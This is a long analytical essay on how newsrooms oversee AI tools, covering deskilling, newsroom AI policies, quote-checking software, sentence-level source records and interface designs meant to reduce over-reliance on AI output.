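A newsroom that meets all four premises today may not continue to meet them. Reisjå and Løvlie argue that extensive use of AI erodes the knowledge that review depends on. They call this a Catch-22 because newsrooms need human expertise to monitor the tools, but staff get less practice building that expertise as newsrooms give more work to the tools.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial automation, argues that people lose skills they don't use regularly. When a machine takes over a process, the operator still has to watch it and step in when it fails, which takes the skills she no longer practises. This loss of skill through automation is called deskilling.

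The argument is plausible, but for journalism it is still mostly a prediction. Reisjå and Løvlie followed the newsrooms for ten months but didn't test anyone's skills at the start or the end. In their best example, the TV2 intern had never learned to spot a loaded phrase about the wealth tax, so the case isn't deskilling in the strict sense. The newsroom gave the task to someone without the relevant expertise, apparently assuming that AI would make up for it. If that becomes normal, the next generation of reporters may not build the knowledge that the economics journalist had.

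Reporters at The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio, send notes to an AI tool that drafts some of their stories, and the paper tells readers at the bottom of those stories that staff have reviewed them. In February 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, complained in a column that a recent graduate had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. According to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*, Quinn argued that relieving reporters of writing had in effect given each of them an extra workday a week.

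Quinn has a better case than his critics allowed. A reporter who attended the meeting and took notes is well placed to check a draft based on them because, unlike many editors, she knows what happened and has the source at hand. If she spends the extra day at council meetings, she may also learn more about the council than a colleague who spends it writing.

But writing a story also helps a reporter find out what she doesn't know. When she tries to write the sentence about the pool closing, she may realise that she never asked what happens if the county pays. A draft written by an AI tool can hide that gap with smooth prose. A reporter who has written a few hundred stories will probably still notice it, but one who has written none, like those the fellowship would have trained, may not. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

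Newsrooms also lose expertise for reasons unrelated to AI. The Plain Dealer had about 400 newsroom employees in the late 1990s and has 71 today, and AI can't have caused most of that decline. At a paper that has cut its economics desk, nobody is left to question the term "working capital", even if the remaining staff have kept up their skills. Quinn says AI helps him keep the people he has.

A newsroom can also escape the Catch-22 if its tool improves fast enough and it doesn't publish more. Fewer errors can then get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the formula above, if 200 items have a 1% error rate and reviewers catch half of the errors, one faulty item remains, compared with two before. But the errors left in a very good tool's output are likely to be the hardest for people to spot, so the catch rate might fall well below half.

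### The case for "controlled change"

*On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. Between May and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch news organisations, including the broadcaster NOS and the newspapers NRC and De Volkskrant. They argue that journalists were actively deciding how to use AI while keeping their professional authority.

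Newsrooms wrote guidelines and kept revising them, and one editor called the rules a "living document". To help draft them, the editor brought in the company's data scientists to talk to the news staff about what AI could do and what limits to set on its use. Journalists at one outlet met in small groups to try out prompts and sent the IT department a wish list. They also thought hard about what the tools were bad at. An editor-in-chief put accuracy and care ahead of speed.

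Some journalists already recognize the problem of over-reliance. One technology journalist worried about a colleague who gives a 30-page report to a model and asks for a summary, because that leaves the thinking to the machine. "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents," he said. Dodds and colleagues argue that this sort of scrutiny helps prevent over-reliance, and that journalists are taking on a new role as supervisors and critical interpreters of AI output.

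The Norwegian study offers considerable support for this view. In January 2025 TV2, VG and Dagbladet planned election chatbots for readers, but all three dropped them. NRK had ruled out AI services aimed at the audience, but it tried to build a system to fact-check live debates, first for viewers and then for presenters. A debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking, and the system couldn't tell which. TV2 also gave up on live fact-checking because, its AI manager said, the technology wasn't good enough to use for anything.

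In each case, journalists tested a tool and rejected it. Weak reader interest also contributed to the decisions to drop the chatbots, but accuracy was a real concern. These decisions are easy to overlook when judging how well human control works, because a chatbot that never launches can't mislead voters or end up on a list of AI scandals. Reisjå and Løvlie acknowledge that the newsrooms put their own standards ahead of the demand for innovation.

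### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from timing. When Dodds and colleagues held their interviews, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and Dutch newsrooms were mostly experimenting. By the time of the Norwegian election, the tools were part of daily work, and VG was measuring how many of its journalists used them. Reporters trying out a new tool look for its mistakes, but after two years of daily use they mostly want to get the story done.

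The researchers also asked the two groups about different things. The Dutch interviewees discussed policies, experiments and what they thought AI should be for. The Norwegian quiz makers described a particular finished product that hundreds of thousands or millions of people had used, and one of them could say roughly how many mistakes it contained. Her newsroom, TV2, had done what the Dutch journalists recommended. It had guidelines, had tested its tools and rejected some, and had trained her to be critical. Errors still got through, which shows that a newsroom can control which tools it adopts and still miss their mistakes when staff are busy.

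The studies are mostly compatible. Dodds and colleagues show that the Dutch journalists had the attitude that the usual argument for human review assumes. They didn't measure whether this attitude helped the journalists catch errors, and interviews about attitudes aren't enough to support their claim that it helps prevent over-reliance.

The two studies do conflict on one point, which is whether AI replaces human expertise. The Dutch journalists saw AI as a complement to that expertise, and Dodds and colleagues treat this as a sign that journalists are keeping control. Reisjå and Løvlie reply that AI partly did replace expertise in Norway, since three of the four organisations assigned their quizzes to people who might not have got the job without AI.

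This is only a possibility. The TV2 intern thought she got the quiz because the political reporters were busy, which could have happened in any election year. TV2's AI manager said only that the quiz had taken a little less time than before.

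## Limits on tasks, sources and volume

Reviewers have fewer errors to miss when less AI-assisted copy reaches them. A newsroom can limit which tasks staff give to AI tools, which sources the tools use, how much they produce, and how it publishes their output. It can set these limits through written rules for staff or restrictions built into the software.

A newspaper editor who doesn't want chatbots to draft stories can say so in a memo, or the paper can buy a tool that answers questions about documents but won't write articles. A reporter who is late with a story can ignore the memo, and if the tool won't write the article, she can still open ChatGPT on her phone.

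### How the limits fail

Benj Edwards broke Ars Technica's rule against publishing AI-generated material when he was ill and in a hurry. He turned to ChatGPT after another tool refused to process a blog post. The newsroom hadn't designed that refusal as a safeguard, but a reporter can also get around a deliberate block by switching tools.

*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reviews 30 research papers. It finds that policies tend to state values without giving practical instructions, and that some permit "appropriate" uses without defining them. Claudia Báez, a consultant who contributed to the briefing, says Latin American newsrooms rarely build their policies into daily work, so journalists often use personal AI tools without oversight.

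Some staff never receive a policy on AI. The Wisconsin State Journal fired a journalist over a story with an invented business, owner and quote, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). According to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, a reporter at the paper told the news outlet Isthmus that she had an AI program on her work computer but had received no training or written policy.

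La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation, gives its staff a custom chatbot that answers questions about when they may use AI. Staff can consult it more quickly than a long document, but it could misstate the policy, so it should link to the relevant clause.

A technical limit only works inside software that the newsroom controls. The newsroom therefore also needs a rule telling staff to use that software, and the software has to be good enough that they don't use other tools instead.

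### Bans on drafting, and permission under review

Most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and for creating images, according to CJR. The bans vary in strictness. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids the student paper's staff to draft or edit with AI, including with Grammarly, but lets them use AI as a search engine. The Austin Chronicle's *AI Policy* bars its editorial staff from writing stories with generative AI, but encourages them to use AI on large sets of documents.

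Axios creates no text with generative AI, but it has a tool called Axiomizer that suggests sharper sentences and better grammar. A reporter could accept suggestions one at a time until the tool had written a good part of the article. Bloomberg tells its journalists not to use AI to write or edit a story "from scratch", which leaves open how much of an existing story AI may rewrite.

Ars Technica's newer rule on material that reporters attribute to a named source is more specific because it addresses how the false quotes got into its story.

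OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, takes the other approach. Its policy allows AI-generated and AI-assisted material as long as journalists and editors have "reviewed, verified, and approved" it. The policy doesn't mention drafting, so a reporter could reasonably conclude that she may have a tool write a first version. But it forbids staff to upload interview transcripts, notes or unpublished reporting to public AI systems. At OPB, the swimming pool reporter couldn't paste her interview into an ordinary chatbot, so the chatbot would have little to draft from. The privacy rule may therefore prevent more AI drafting than the section on accuracy does.

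The Wall Street Journal also relies on review. It says on its website that its newsroom uses AI for data investigations, article summaries and translation, among other things, and promises that a journalist reviews work with AI inputs before publication (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). The summaries include "Key Points", three bullet points that summarise an article. The Journal uses a button beside them to tell readers that an AI tool created the summary from the article's text (Roush, 2025, *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*).

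The Journal's guidelines are deliberately encouraging. Tess Jeffers, who leads the newsroom's AI work, told CJR that they open with the "incredible opportunities" of AI, and that the first prohibition comes five paragraphs down. *WSJ staff ranks themselves high in AI usage* (Roush, 2026) reports that she surveyed the newsroom informally in November 2024 and again a year later, and found that experimentation had more than doubled. The guidelines may have contributed little to that increase, since AI use was growing in many newsrooms. VG in Norway went further and required journalists to put any new idea to an AI service before discussing it with a colleague, Reisjå and Løvlie report. VG wanted 80% of its journalists to use AI.

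If a newsroom allows AI use but requires review, it can still publish errors when everyone follows the rules, because the reviewer may miss them, whereas a ban fails when someone breaks it. But review also covers copy from journalists who would have ignored a ban, if they admit to using AI.

The New York Times uses both approaches. Its freelancers may not use generative AI to draft, edit, improve or rephrase any part of a story, according to Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use*, but its staff may use AI to tighten paragraphs and suggest edits, TechSpot reports. One justification is that the paper can approve tools for its staff and train them, but can't see what freelancers do at home. Staff copy can still contain errors, as it did when a Times bureau chief supplied the false Poilievre quote.

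### Chatbots for readers

Nobody can review a live chatbot's answer before the reader sees it. Martin Schori, who used to run AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions. Checking seven million answers at one minute each would take one person more than 50 years of full-time work.

NRK's internal policy avoids the problem by ruling out audience-facing services that use generative AI. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on drafting with AI because colleagues and readers can see a public chatbot but not a reporter pasting her notes into one. Reisjå and Løvlie found that NRK still explored whether AI could let voters customise its election quiz without breaking the policy.

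Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes an exception for chatbot answers, which newsrooms may publish without prior review if the tools have clear safeguards, are trained on verified material and are regularly monitored by editors. VG took a weaker precaution by labelling its general chatbot, HeiVG, a "non-editorial service" to signal that it couldn't fully vouch for the answers. Such a label may lower readers' expectations, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. VG removed the chatbot in March 2026 because too few people used it.

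Schori says Aftonbladet hasn't received any emails about its chatbot, and believes people use it because it works. But a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain, so the lack of emails is weak evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

### Tools confined to chosen documents

A newsroom can also limit a tool to documents an editor chooses, such as council minutes and the paper's own articles. The tool searches only those documents and cites the passages it uses, as NotebookLM does. The language model is instructed to answer only from those passages, or to indicate that they don't contain the answer.

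The search is a technical limit, because the software can't retrieve a document that isn't in the collection. The instruction is a weaker limit, because the model can still add material from its training or overstate the passages, which is how NotebookLM made errors in the TikTok test. A stricter tool would show the reporter the passages without writing an answer.

Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot called Chat Migrante that draws only on selected official sources and Factchequeado's own journalism. It therefore shouldn't repeat a rumour from an online forum, but it can repeat an old rule if an official page goes out of date. According to the Reuters Institute, Factchequeado tests the chatbot every two weeks and negotiated regular automated tests with its supplier, but the institute doesn't report the results.

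Few newsrooms can build their own tools, so the supplier may control the limits. CNTI cites a 2025 study of 16 AI tools' terms of service, which found that most let the developer change the terms without notice. Factchequeado's automated tests are therefore sensible to ask for, since a newsroom that tests a tool only before buying it may not notice when its behavior changes.

Citations help only if someone opens them. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute.

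### Caps on volume

Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. Sannuta Raghu, who leads its AI work, told the Reuters Institute that staff now very closely check copy they would once have been comfortable publishing, and that this causes fatigue. The Reuters Institute article doesn't give the size of the limit or say whether Scroll catches more errors as a result.

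A newsroom could set such a cap by working out how long a proper review takes. If $T$ is the time a reviewer has each day and $r$ is the time each item needs, she can review at most

$$N = \frac{T}{r}$$

items. An editor with two hours for review and items that need eight minutes each can handle 15. If she receives 25, she has less than five minutes for each.

Counting items can mislead, though. A newsletter summary might take four minutes to check, and an article based on a three-hour council meeting might take 40. Two such articles and ten summaries would fill the editor's two hours, while 15 such articles would take her ten hours. A cap in minutes is therefore better than a cap in items, provided that somebody occasionally measures how long the checks take.

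A newsroom that limits how many drafts an editor reviews each day also has to limit how many the tools produce, or accept that it will discard some. If the tools keep producing 25 drafts a day and the editor stops at 15, the other ten have to wait, or someone will be tempted to publish them unread.

A ban on drafting with AI also limits how much a newsroom can publish. The union contract at the magazine Current Affairs lets journalists use AI in their work, but not to write or illustrate articles. Werdmuller (2026) argues in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* that this leaves the magazine unable to publish at high volume or speed, which he considers an advantage. Publishers that depend on advertising and traffic might consider it a disadvantage.

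### Blocking direct publication

A newsroom can prevent an AI tool from publishing anything by itself. Journalists usually publish through a content management system, the software that stores articles and puts them online. The newsroom lets the tool's account save drafts there but not publish them, so a person has to log in and publish each one.

At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and can use a "kill switch" if one goes wrong, according to Jane Barrett, the agency's head of product, in CJR. Unlike a publication block, which can stop the first bad article, a kill switch stops a tool only after someone notices a problem.

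The block doesn't suit every task. Ben Welsh, the founder of a Reuters team, says in CJR's *How We're Using AI* (2025) that the team publishes hundreds of charts a week automatically. Staff can test a program before it goes live if it draws the same kind of chart from each new set of figures, but a language model is much harder to test because it writes different sentences each time.

Blocking publication until someone approves a draft doesn't ensure that anyone has checked it. An editor with 50 drafts and an hour left can approve them all without opening a source. The block is more effective if the system also prevents publication until a specific check is complete, and quotations are a good first check to require.

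### A quote check

Ordinary search software can find most made-up quotes, as long as the newsroom has the source in writing. The check has five steps:

1. Extract every string of words between quotation marks, along with the name of the supposed speaker. If a quote contains an ellipsis, treat the words on each side as separate strings.
2. Ignore differences in capital letters, spacing and the style of quotation marks, but leave the words alone.
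3. Search the original transcript or document for an exact match. The reporter's notes won't do, because an AI tool may have supplied the quotes in them.
4. Save the location of each match, and flag every string without one.
5. Have a person open the source, first for the flagged quotes and then for the matches.

In the swimming pool interview, the council leader said, "We may have to close the pool in the spring if the county grant falls through. Nobody on this council wants that." Suppose an AI draft attributes three quotes to him:

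| Quote in the draft | Search result | After opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody on this council wants that" | Exact match | He said it about closing the pool, so the reporter keeps it. |
| "Without the county's money, the pool might have to shut in spring" | Flagged | He said something similar, so she uses his own words or removes the quotation marks. |
| "This is the hardest decision of my career" | Flagged | He said nothing like it, so she deletes it. |

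The software treats the paraphrase and the invention the same way, and only the reporter can tell them apart. It would also have flagged the false Poilievre quote if someone had transcribed his speech.

Accepting near matches would reduce the number of flags, but it would also let through misquotes that change the meaning. "We will have to close the pool in the spring" shares nine of its ten words, in the same order, with what the leader said. A program that accepted a 90% match would pass it, although the one changed word turns a possibility into a decision. Near matches are useful for showing the reporter where to look, but they shouldn't be enough to clear a quote.

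A quote that matches exactly can still mislead. The draft could quote the leader as saying "We may have to close the pool in the spring" and leave out the grant. It could put "Nobody on this council wants that" after a paragraph about selling the site to a developer, which he never discussed. It could also attribute his words to another councillor, so the reporter has to read the sentences around each match.

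The transcript can be wrong as well. If the software transcribes "can't" as "can", a quote with the wrong word will still match the transcript. Khari Johnson, a reporter at CalMatters, told CJR that he always listens back to an interview to check the transcription.

The search also ignores everything outside quotation marks, so it would not flag "The leader said the council will close the pool." Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, gives a chatbot sections of his book along with interview transcripts and asks whether his account matches what his sources said. This could catch an overstated paraphrase that an exact search would miss. But the chatbot's answer can also be wrong, so it is better used alongside the search than instead of it.

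### Scroll's "News Atom"

A quote check starts with a finished article and works back to the source. Scroll is trying to attach source information to each sentence when it stores an article. *The News Atom* (Raghu, 2025) compares this method, which Raghu developed, with the data in a digital photograph file that records the time, place and camera used.

Every sentence gets its own record with 15 fields, and some of these contain further fields. For the council leader's first sentence, part of the record might look like this:

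| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `atom_id` | POL0412 |
| `atom_status` | active |
| `information_type` | sensemaking |
| `knowledge_type` | expectation |
| `source` | the council leader said |
| `direct_quote` | true |
| `original_text` | "We may have to close the pool in the spring if the county grant falls through," the council leader said. |

The information type shows whether a sentence reports what happened or explains what it means, and the knowledge type gives the sentence's role in the story. If the paper updates the sentence, it creates a new record that points to the old one, whose status changes to "superseded". If a sentence proves false, its status changes to "retracted", but its record remains.

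This could make source restrictions more precise. An AI tool that searched only active records wouldn't retrieve a sentence the paper had withdrawn, even if the rest of the article was still online. A tool that kept the attribution attached would also be less likely to state the leader's prediction as fact.

In this format, a record marked as a direct quote is invalid without a source. But the source is just the attribution printed in the sentence, such as "the council leader said", so the invented line about the hardest decision of his career would satisfy the rule if the draft attributed it to him. Somebody still has to check the quote against the recording.

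Labelling every sentence also takes work. If an AI tool does it, staff have to check the labels too, which is a problem for a newsroom that already limits how much AI output they review. Raghu presents the News Atom as a design exercise for others to test and challenge. According to the Reuters Institute, Scroll has been putting it into use, and the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether it could become a standard.

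### The dispute over AI drafts

In The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026), student editors George Porteous, Amina Wase and Anna Yang defend their ban mainly on educational grounds. They argue that writing and editing teach critical thinking, and that the frustrations are part of learning. They also worry that relying on AI could limit the reporting their staff imagine they can do. In CJR, the technology writer Brian Merchant makes a similar case for professionals. He thinks automating headlines and opening sentences could dull journalists' skills, so he struggles through writing his own.

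Other supporters of a ban are more concerned with readers. Emilia David, a reporter at VentureBeat, uses ChatGPT for summaries and research but won't let AI write for her, even though writing is her least favourite task. She thinks readers deserve to hear even formulaic news, such as company earnings, from a person who understands why it matters. According to Werdmuller, Nathan J. Robinson of Current Affairs argues that AI should help workers instead of replacing them, and that readers shouldn't mistake machine output for a person's thoughts.

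The argument for AI drafts is strongest for routine copy. Dagbladet's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that its tool for rewriting other outlets' stories usually produces very good drafts, which have often become the day's most read articles. Chris Quinn of The Plain Dealer values AI drafting because it frees time for reporting. On opinion pieces, according to Nover, the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal points out that assistants have long written articles for prominent people, and says the lasting question is whether the writing is good.

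The two sides often have different kinds of copy in mind. If the council publishes new opening hours for the pool, the reporter learns very little by writing them up herself. A tool can draft the item, and she can check all the hours against the council's notice. The story about the closure requires her to decide whether to lead with the missing grant, the lost swimming lessons or the leader's reluctance. Writing it may also show her what she forgot to ask.

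A ban therefore makes good sense for the closure story and for student newspapers, which exist partly to train people. It is harder to justify for opening hours, unless one shares David's view that journalists owe readers a human writer. A test showing that AI drafts contain no more errors than human ones wouldn't refute that view, because it isn't about accuracy. Dagbladet's rewritten stories are riskier than a list of opening hours, because the reporter may have only another outlet's article to check the draft against.

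Newsrooms can also save time without having AI draft articles. Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards and AI practices at Axios, hopes that AI will transcribe and summarise council and school board meetings that nobody covers now. Reporters would look for stories in the summaries, then call sources and write the articles themselves. They would still miss any story the summaries left out, but they now miss nearly everything said at those meetings.

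### Whether journalists follow the rules

There is little good evidence on how often journalists break AI rules. CNTI expects them to mostly follow AI policies, citing research on journalists' tweets which found that they generally complied with social media policies, even when the rules restricted what they could say.

The comparison is weak, because tweets are public and AI use is usually private. Before Listín Diario, a newspaper in the Dominican Republic, had any AI guidelines, its editors noticed that their reporters' writing style was changing. In LatAm Journalism Review's *How legacy news organizations in Latin America are building AI policies*, Yadimir Crespo, who coordinates the paper's investigative unit, called AI editing an "open secret" that people seemed embarrassed to discuss. If reporters hid their AI use when no rule forbade it, a ban could make them hide it more carefully.

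Editors who refuse AI-written articles can still publish one unknowingly, because they often can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied said they would accept an AI-written opinion piece. Abu-Fadel adds that detection remains difficult.

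Very broad bans are probably the hardest to enforce. In the 2024 survey, three in ten British journalists said they used AI for grammar or copy-editing at least monthly, and many of them would break The Stanford Daily's rule if they worked there. Journalists who get used to ignoring a ban on AI copy-editing may also take the rule about quotations less seriously.

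## Interface designs that make users check

A newsroom can also change what a reporter has to see or do before accepting a tool's output, without limiting what the tool can do. For example, a reporter could still have a chatbot summarise a council meeting, but the button that copies the summary into her story would stay disabled until she answered a question about it or opened the passages it is based on.

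Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think for themselves before they accept AI output. It is meant to counter automation bias at the moment when it does harm. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a professional who is about to act on a first impression. An interface might prompt users to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or to consider what could be wrong with the AI's answer.

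### Questions about the AI's plan

In July and August 2025, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people from Prolific, an online research panel. Each person reviewed AI output for five writing tasks: a library notice, a report on product reviews, a persuasive essay, tidied city council minutes and a shortened news article. For each task, they saw GPT-4o's plan, then a draft based on it.

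The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and carried it into the drafts. The plan for the product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for the council minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for the news article had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, went through the forcing step, then rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if the participant identified the planted error or correctly found nothing wrong.

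Suppose a plan for the swimming pool story includes the step "Open with the council's decision to close the pool". With an assumptions prompt, the reporter considers what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. One answer is that the council has made a decision, which it hasn't. With a "what if" prompt, she picks the most critical step and says what would happen if it failed or changed. She could answer that the opening would be weak, and never notice that the council hasn't made a decision.

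The four groups ranked as follows:

| Group | People | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 45 | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Both prompts | 59 | Second highest | In between | Second lowest |
| Neither prompt | 60 | Second lowest | In between | Highest |
| "What if" prompt | 50 | Lowest | Highest | Second highest |

The assumptions group was significantly more accurate than the "what if" group and over-relied significantly less. No other difference in the table was statistically significant, so chance could explain why the assumptions group did better than people who saw no prompt, and why the "what if" group was less accurate than they were. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance, but their tests show only that it did better than the "what if" prompt.

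The effect was also modest. The researchers report its size as Cramér's $V$, which was 0.19 for over-reliance. For two groups of nearly equal size, the gap between their rates is about

$$2V\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the over-reliance rate in the two groups together. The square root can't exceed one half, so the gap was at most about 19 percentage points. For accuracy it was at most about 12.

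The paper also appears to contradict itself. Its appendix repeats the accuracy comparison with a statistical model that allows for differences between people, and in that version the assumptions group has the lowest "accuracy" and the "what if" group the highest. The model probably predicts wrong judgements instead of right ones, because it also gives higher "accuracy" on the tasks with planted errors, where the main results show lower accuracy. If so, the appendix supports the ranking in the table, but the researchers should confirm this before a newsroom buys software based on it.

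Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the prompts might help. Many went back to the source material while answering the prompts, including some who had hardly looked at it before. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step in the plan that turned out to rely on information that wasn't in the source material.

Participants were poor judges of which design worked. Those who got both prompts rated them more helpful than those who got only one did, but they did not over-rely significantly less than any other group. A newsroom that chooses an interface by asking staff which one they like could easily choose the wrong one.

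GPT-4o had also written the multiple-choice options for the assumptions prompts. Participants could type their own answer, but someone who only picks from the list may miss an assumption the model left out. An editor who knows the subject could write better options for an important story, though not for every newsletter item.

### Evidence, explanations and stated certainty

A tool can also show reasons for its answer, the evidence behind it, or how certain it is. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues showed three groups the AI's verdict and a certainty percentage. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the level of certainty.

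One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. The explanation of the certainty listed passages that had raised or lowered it.

| Explanation shown | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
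|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. People who saw reasons for the certainty used slightly fewer wrong verdicts, but also slightly fewer correct ones, which looks more like general caution than better judgement.

Stated certainty had a clearer effect. Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Warren and colleagues don't report how much of that drop came from wrong verdicts. They chose the claims so that high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were wrong equally often, which meant the stated certainty couldn't help participants decide which verdicts to reject. By being more careful when certainty was low, participants probably rejected correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. A certainty score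 can help a reporter only if the tool is wrong more often when the score is low, and a newsroom should test that before displaying the score.

Every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether providing evidence reduces over-reliance. It does show that people will look at evidence when it is close at hand. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their experiment, the documents opened beside the verdict, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. But each claim had only two documents, and the experiment's whole purpose was fact-checking, so a reporter with a 90-page budget report may be less thorough.

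Explanations drew participants' attention away from the evidence. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some participants used the explanations to spot errors in the AI's reasoning, but this works only if they compare the explanation with the evidence. A newsroom tool therefore seems safer if it shows the passage first and gives the explanation only when the reporter asks for it.

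The passage also needs to appear with its source's name and date. In one study, researchers removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess which were reliable from the format and language. Some found passages with statistics more credible. A reporter might likewise trust a developer's brochure because it contains an impressive figure.

### What an overlap score can show

Another design shows writers how much of their text resembles the AI's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* computes this in four ways. The simplest is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in either:

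$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of words in the writer's text and $B$ is the set in the AI's. A score of 1 means the two texts use exactly the same words, and 0 means they share none.

Suppose the chatbot writes, "The council will close the pool in the spring." The reporter could publish any of these sentences:

| Published sentence | Jaccard score | Faithful to the interview? |
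|---|---|---|
| The council will close the pool in the spring. | 7/7 = 1.00 | No |
| The council may close the pool in the spring if a county grant falls through. | 6/14 = 0.43 | Yes |
| Swimmers are to lose their pool next spring. | 2/13 = 0.15 | No |

The reporter changed nearly all the words in the sentence with the lowest overlap score but kept the mistake, so low overlap doesn't prove that she thought for herself. The corrected sentence scores almost three times as high. High overlap isn't over-reliance in itself, since a reporter who checks an accurate summary against the recording has no reason to rewrite it.

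The other three scores are meant to detect subtler influence. One labels each word with its part of speech and compares the patterns. Another uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. The last compares whether sentences are positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers tried the scores on 47 people, who each wrote two pieces about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. Two pieces about the same story will share many words anyway, so the researchers also compared the unaided pieces with the suggestion their writers had never seen.

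| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Words and parts of speech | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

All four scores rose when people saw the suggestion, though the rise was not statistically significant for meaning and was borderline for words. Scores rose most when the AI supplied a complete answer and less when it supplied a five-point outline, which may mean that outlines leave writers more freedom. But people got complete answers only for an analytical task and outlines only for a creative one, so the difference could come from the task.

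The researchers had checked that every suggestion was accurate, so there were no wrong ones to accept. The experiment therefore measured how much AI text people adopted, but not over-reliance.

They then built an editor in which a writer pastes any AI text she has used, and bars beside her draft show how much it overlaps with that text as she types. Four students tested it. One tried to lower the bars, and another noticed that they were low and said, "I could rely more on it." The trial shows that people notice and react to the bars, but not that they make fewer mistakes. In a newsroom, a reporter could lower the bars by paraphrasing the summary without opening the recording, and would then be publishing something like the sentence about swimmers.

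### A summary that stays locked

The most useful parts of these designs could fit on one newsroom screen. Suppose the swimming pool reporter asks for a summary of the council meeting. The software could handle it like this:

1. It divides the summary into separate claims and disables the export button.
2. When she selects a claim, it opens the source passage beside it, with the speaker's name, the surrounding sentences and a button that plays the recording.
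3. She marks the claim as supported, changes it or deletes it. If she changes it, she has to compare the new wording with the passage too.
4. It asks her what the summary takes for granted, and lets her type an answer.
5. It enables export once she has dealt with every claim.

She has a good chance of noticing that the claim is more certain than the source when "The council will close the pool in the spring" is on the left and "We may have to" is on the right. The sentence about the grant is there too. A quote check would have missed this claim.

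The screen doesn't show what the chatbot left out, such as the most important speech of the evening. The question about assumptions might lead her to look for omissions, but she would do better to skim the agenda and check that the summary covers each item. The software also chooses which transcript passages to show her. If it picks an opponent's remark that the council "will close the pool whatever happens", the claim will look supported, so she needs to be able to search the whole transcript.

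The fact-checking experiment showed that people can open a passage without judging it well, so the screen prompts her for a decision on each claim instead of just recording that she clicked.

None of the three studies set out to test journalists, and none tested a screen like this one. A reporter usually knows more about her story than a panel member knows about a set of product reviews, so she might get more from the same prompts. She might also resent the prompts more because she has a deadline.

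### Time, habit and workarounds

Whether the extra checking time is worthwhile depends on how long the work would take without AI. If a summary has 12 claims and each takes 30 seconds to check, the screen adds six minutes. People needed hours to write each long meeting summary in Hilke Schellmann's test, so the tool would still save a lot of time even if each claim took five minutes to check. But checking a three-sentence newsletter item about a colleague's article could take as long as writing it, so the lock makes little sense there, and perhaps the AI summary doesn't either.

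Habit is harder to deal with. A reporter who handles ten such summaries a day would open 120 passages. If one claim in 40 is wrong, 117 of those passages will match what she has just read, and after a few weeks she may start marking claims as supported without reading the passage. The studies were too short to show how quickly this happens. Participants in the writing experiment saw their prompt five times in about an hour, and those in the fact-checking experiment judged eight claims in about half an hour.

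Locking fewer claims would help keep the check unusual enough to notice. The most common errors in the TikTok test were overstated interpretations and missing attributions. A better rule than locking quotations and figures, which are easy to check, would be to lock every claim about what somebody said, wants or plans to do, and every claim about what an event means. The tool could leave details such as the date of the meeting unlocked.

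A reporter in a hurry can also get round the lock by marking all 12 claims as supported in 20 seconds, retyping the summary into her story, or pasting the transcript into a chatbot that has no lock. A minimum delay for each passage would stop the fastest clicking, but it would also needlessly slow down a reporter who knows the meeting well because she was there.

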